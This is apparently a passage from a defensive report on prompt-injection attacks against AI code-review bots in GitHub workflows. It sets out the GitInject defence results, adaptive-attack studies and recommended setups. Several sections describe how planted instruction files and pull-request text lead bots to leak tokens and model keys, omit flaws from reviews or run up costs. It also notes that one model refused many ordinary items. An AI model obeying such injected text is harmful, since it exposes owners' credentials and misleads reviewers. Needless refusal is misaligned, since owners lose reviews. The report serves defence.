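Three of the four thefts relied on the repository token that the checkout step had saved on disk, so stopping that step from saving the token prevents them. The fourth still works because it takes Google's model key from the Gemini CLI's own process. Isbarov and colleagues recommend turning off token saving first because it is the only defence in the table that caused no tasks to fail.

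Restricting tools stopped all four thefts, including the one aimed at the model key, because each needed a shell command. It didn't stop verdict manipulation, which succeeds when the review leaves something out, or the attack that runs up the owner's bill, since the owner pays for a long answer whether or not the bot has tools. The restriction also prevented the bot from doing the one task that needs a shell.

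Removing Markdown files deletes CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md before the agent starts, so all six instruction-file attacks failed. It did not affect the three attacks in the description. Only this defence and the author filter stopped any verdict manipulation when used alone.

Restricting tools and removing Markdown each prevented the bots from completing one task. The bots still completed four tasks with both measures in place, so the two measures probably blocked the same task. That was most likely the documentation check, if that bot used shell commands to read Markdown files. A project where one job needs a shell and another needs the documentation could lose both jobs.

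The three combined measures also partly overlap. Removing Markdown leaves only one theft, which either of the other two measures stops. If the measures don't interfere with each other, removing Markdown and turning off the saved token would be enough to reduce the count to two. Restricting tools would then matter only for attacks outside the nine, such as a theft through the description that targets a different credential.

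The author filter stopped all nine attacks because they came from accounts outside its trusted list. It would have stopped none of them if they had come from a listed account. The suite includes no stolen maintainer account, no automated account that the filter admits and no harmful instruction file that someone has already merged. The filter's task score depends just as much on the suite. The filter refuses every outsider's pull request, so a project whose contributors are mostly outsiders would lose most of its reviews, rather than the one in five lost in this suite.

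Advisory-only permissions let the bot comment but not merge. All nine attacks still succeeded because none of them needs a merge. Before anyone can merge the change, the bot has already posted the key in a comment, left the flaw out of its review or incurred charges for the owner. The defence might look better if success meant that vulnerable code reached the main branch, but that result would depend on how carefully a person checked the change, which the experiment did not measure. It is also unclear why the bot failed one of the five tasks under this configuration, since none of them obviously needs permission to merge.

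With all four measures in place, no attack succeeded and the bots completed three tasks. The author filter alone also stopped every attack and let the bots complete more tasks, so the other three measures added no protection in these results. They are still worth having in case the filter fails, as it did when Wiz got past it with automated accounts.

The experiment did not test a content classifier, so it cannot show whether one would protect a bot better than an author filter or lose fewer reviews. It also did not test labels around untrusted text, quarantined readers, instruction files loaded from the base branch or human approval.

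### Limits of the results

The fractions count scenarios, so a result of three out of nine does not mean an attack has a 33% chance of working. The results also depend on which attacks the researchers chose. Removing Markdown did better than restricting tools because six of the nine attacks use an instruction file. Restricting tools would have done better in a suite mostly of thefts through the description. Isbarov and colleagues likewise describe the fractions as coverage of their selected suite, not as a success rate for all attacks.

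The task scores are even coarser. Each of the five tasks is scored as either completed or not, so the smallest loss the experiment can record is 20%. A defence that made every review slightly worse might not lower the score.

Five runs also leave a lot of uncertainty about each attack. When an attack fails in all n runs, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval (a standard range for a proportion) is z² / (n + z²), where z is 1.96. For five runs this is 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. By the same method, an attack that succeeded in all five runs could have a true success rate as low as 56.6%. An upper limit below 10% would require 35 failures in a row, and a limit of 5% would require about 73.

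An attack that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row. It would then appear in the results as a failure, even though an attacker could keep sending it.

This uncertainty matters most when the outcome depends on the model's behaviour. If the token is not on the disk, no attempt can read it from there, so the five runs mainly confirm that the setting works as intended. No such mechanism guarantees a model's refusal, so five runs are much weaker evidence that the model will keep refusing.

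Vendors have also released newer models since these tests, and some have changed how their tools handle instruction files, so the values in the first row of the table would probably be lower today. The effect of removing a credential or a tool should last longer because it does not depend on which model the bot uses, although a new version of the agent may add another route to the same credential.

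### What an adapting attacker would add

The nine attacks were fixed, but a real attacker can change an attack after seeing it fail. This can reverse the result for defences that rely on the model. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the owner's request after the untrusted text. Their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly found that a sanitiser, a filter that cleans text before the model reads it, failed noticeably only once an attacking model had ten rounds to revise its text against that defence.

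Newer models resist better, but a strong attacker still gets through. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, resisted in 87% of the scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% after 320. Three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) resisted in no more than 5% after 150. Argon was also the attacking model in these tests. The weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash never succeeded against Argon within 150 attempts. A resistance rate therefore applies only to attackers about as capable as the one in the test.

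These scenarios used simulated tools and harmless goals, and Google had switched off the protections that normally surround its models. A model may follow a harmless instruction more readily than a request to publish a key. But an instruction to skip one kind of finding can also look harmless. The rates may therefore be a better guide to verdict manipulation than to credential theft.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a filter that checked each answer in application code let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. A review bot's posting job could check for the bot's own keys in the same way, although that would not help against a manipulated verdict.

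Most of the GitInject defences are also ordinary software, so an attacker would have to find another route into the workflow rather than just reword the injection. Some routes are already known, such as the file tool that Microsoft used to get past a restricted shell. An adaptive test of these defences should report which routes the attacker tried as well as how often the attacks succeeded.

An attacker trying to manipulate the verdict would revise both the text and the code. In tests by Gong and colleagues, a review by Fable 5.1 kept out 26 of the 33 flawed changes after one round but only 18 after three. Stopping after one submission would have overstated the number caught by almost half. None of the five stronger strategies lost any more catches after the third round, so even a short adaptive test can reveal much of the weakness.

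GitInject already includes an attacking model that rewrites an injection after each failure. GitInject's fast mode rebuilds only the prompt and queries the model directly, so each attempt takes under five seconds, while a live run usually takes one or two minutes. The fast mode can improve the wording of an attack, but researchers would need live runs to find new routes to a credential.

### What simulated benchmarks miss

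Most published results on prompt-injection defences come from benchmarks that imitate an agent's tools. To check how well such results carry over to real workflows, Isbarov and colleagues wrote ten attack tasks for GitHub workflows and added them to three of these benchmarks. They combined the tasks with five models and two jobs, reviewing a pull request and repairing a failed build. Of the 100 combinations, 69 worked in all three benchmarks and had a matching result from a real workflow.

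| Benchmark | Real successes it missed (of 14) | Real failures it counted as successes (of 55) | Agreement with GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |

The simulators missed real attacks because their imitation shell is not connected to a real runner. When a model obeys an injected instruction and looks for a saved credential, the simulated command returns nothing and the benchmark records the attack as failed. On GitHub, the same command returns a live token. AgentDojo also wrongly predicted that eight attacks would succeed, because it does not reproduce the sandbox and network rules that block them in a real workflow.

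Overall agreement is a misleading measure here. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail, and their predictions matched the results on GitHub more often than AgentDojo's did because most attacks failed.

The gap looks large because six of the ten tasks chosen depend on details of a real runner. Isbarov and colleagues point out that adding these details to the benchmarks would narrow it. Their result is a criticism of using these three benchmarks for this purpose, not of simulation in general.

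Simulated tests can understate or overstate how well a defence works. If a simulated theft fails because no token exists, a defence that removes the token appears to have no effect. If a simulated attack succeeds where the real sandbox would have stopped it, a detector may get credit for blocking something that was never a threat. Simulation is better suited to testing whether a model follows injected text, which is how Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo therefore doesn't show that a review bot's credentials are safe. A maintainer can ask the vendor for results from a real workflow or test the bot in a throwaway repository with worthless credentials.

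### Real attacks replayed against current models

No independent team appears to have repeated GitInject's defence experiment. In the closest newer comparison, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) collected attacks that people had posted on GitHub. They searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text, which GitHub does not display but an agent receives. They found 43 attacks, nearly all in issues, and replayed each against five models, once as posted and once with the hidden text removed.

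Four of the five models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, never followed an injected instruction. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, followed eight of the 43 (19%). Removing the undisplayed text, a form of content isolation, reduced this to zero.

That zero depends on how the attacks were selected, much as the author filter's did. The search covered only undisplayed text, so removing such text necessarily removed every injection in the sample. It would not affect instructions in displayed text. Removing all undisplayed text would also disrupt the many projects that use it to coordinate their own agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing it only when outsiders wrote it.

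Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 22 of the 43 items as posted, and six after the text was removed. A refusal stops the attack, but the owner loses the review or the sorting of the issue. An attacker might therefore be able to switch off a bot's review by including text that the model will not process.

Each model responded to each attack only once, and the tools were imitations, so this study has some of the same weaknesses as the simulators. It is better evidence about which attacks people attempt and whether current models comply than about what would happen on a real runner.

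### A public project that must accept strangers' pull requests

An author filter wouldn't suit a volunteer project that wants its bot to review every outside contribution automatically. Of the defences measured, the three-part combination is the best starting point, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for projects of this kind, though the project could improve on it.

1. **Instruction files.** Run the bot from the project's default branch and pass it the contributor's diff as text. The agent then loads only instruction files that the project has already merged, and it keeps the documentation that deleting Markdown would remove. This needs the `pull_request_target` trigger and, from 2 December, a policy that allows it.
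2. **Credentials.** Turn off the saved token, give the agent read-only access and keep the model key in a proxy. No other secret should be available to the job.
3. **Tools.** Allow the agent to read and search files but not to use a shell. Run the tests in a separate job without secrets, and treat their output as untrusted text.
4. **Output.** Let a separate job post one comment on the pull request that started the run. The bot should not be able to add labels, approve changes or merge them.
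5. **Cost.** Reject very long descriptions before calling the model, limit the length of its answer and cap the number of runs per day.
6. **Merging.** Require a person to approve every merge and to treat a review with no findings as no evidence of safety. For sensitive code, add a second security review that does not see the contributor's explanations.

GitInject did not test this exact design. The first three steps should stop the same seven attacks as the measured combination, because they remove the same instruction files, credentials and commands. They do not stop an attacker from manipulating the verdict through the pull-request description or from running up the bill.

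The fifth step limits the bill. Isbarov and colleagues measured a cost of $1.11 for a successful attack, so a cap of 40 runs a day would hold the loss to about $44, and the length limits should reduce it further. However, an attacker who uses all 40 runs prevents honest contributors from getting a review that day.

The main remaining harm is a false verdict. The second security review makes a misleading description less effective, but a contributor can still revise the code until the bot stops flagging it. The person who approves the merge then has to find any remaining flaw without the bot's help.

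The project also gives up the bot's ability to run its own tests to confirm a suspicion, and contributors have to shorten long descriptions. The second review will probably raise some extra false alarms. Maintainers still have to examine every change, so the bot saves them less time than a bot whose approvals count.

Attacks of this kind seem to be rare. Nakibly and Babo found about one attack in every 3.3 million items, although they counted only undisplayed text. Many of the attacks targeted prominent projects, so a small project could reasonably skip the second security review. The first four steps are still worthwhile because they take little work once set up.

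### A company repository where only staff contribute

In a private repository where every contributor has write access, the author filter has almost no downside. The default check in the Claude Code Action or the Codex Action is enough, and the ordinary `pull_request` trigger provides the model key because the changes come from branches of the same repository. The task that the filter blocked in GitInject should work here, since every contributor is on the list.

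The company should next decide how to handle automated accounts. Dependabot's pull requests can quote text from outside developers, so it is simplest to leave them out of automated review. Exceptions for bots are riskier if the repository is public, because Wiz found that an attacker could register an allowed app's name if nobody else had taken it.

The filter does not help when a trusted person brings in hostile text, such as by pasting a customer's bug report into a description. The company should also turn off the saved token and load instruction files from the base branch. Judging by which attacks survived each defence in GitInject, these two measures would leave only verdict manipulation through the description and the attack on the bill, even without restricting tools. The company can then let the bot use a shell to build the code and run tests, if the shell runs in a container with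 no secrets and a short list of allowed network domains. Isbarov and colleagues did not measure this combination, so the company should test it with harmless credentials first.

The bot should also have access only to the repository it reviews, so that a hijacked bot cannot show one team's code to people who lack access to it.

A stolen staff account is the most serious remaining danger. Under the `pull_request` trigger, GitHub runs the workflow file from the proposed change. A thief with write access could edit that file and take the job's secrets without prompt injection, so no restriction on the agent would help. The company can reduce the damage by giving the bot its own model key with a spending limit and by keeping publishing keys where such a workflow can't reach them.

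A thief or a dishonest employee could also manipulate the bot's verdict. The company should require approval from a second member of staff and not count the bot's approval towards the required number.

The company loses automated reviews for dependency updates and for contractors without write access. Staff also cannot test a new instruction file on the bot until someone merges it. Unlike the public project's bot, the company's bot can still run code to check whether a suspected bug is real.
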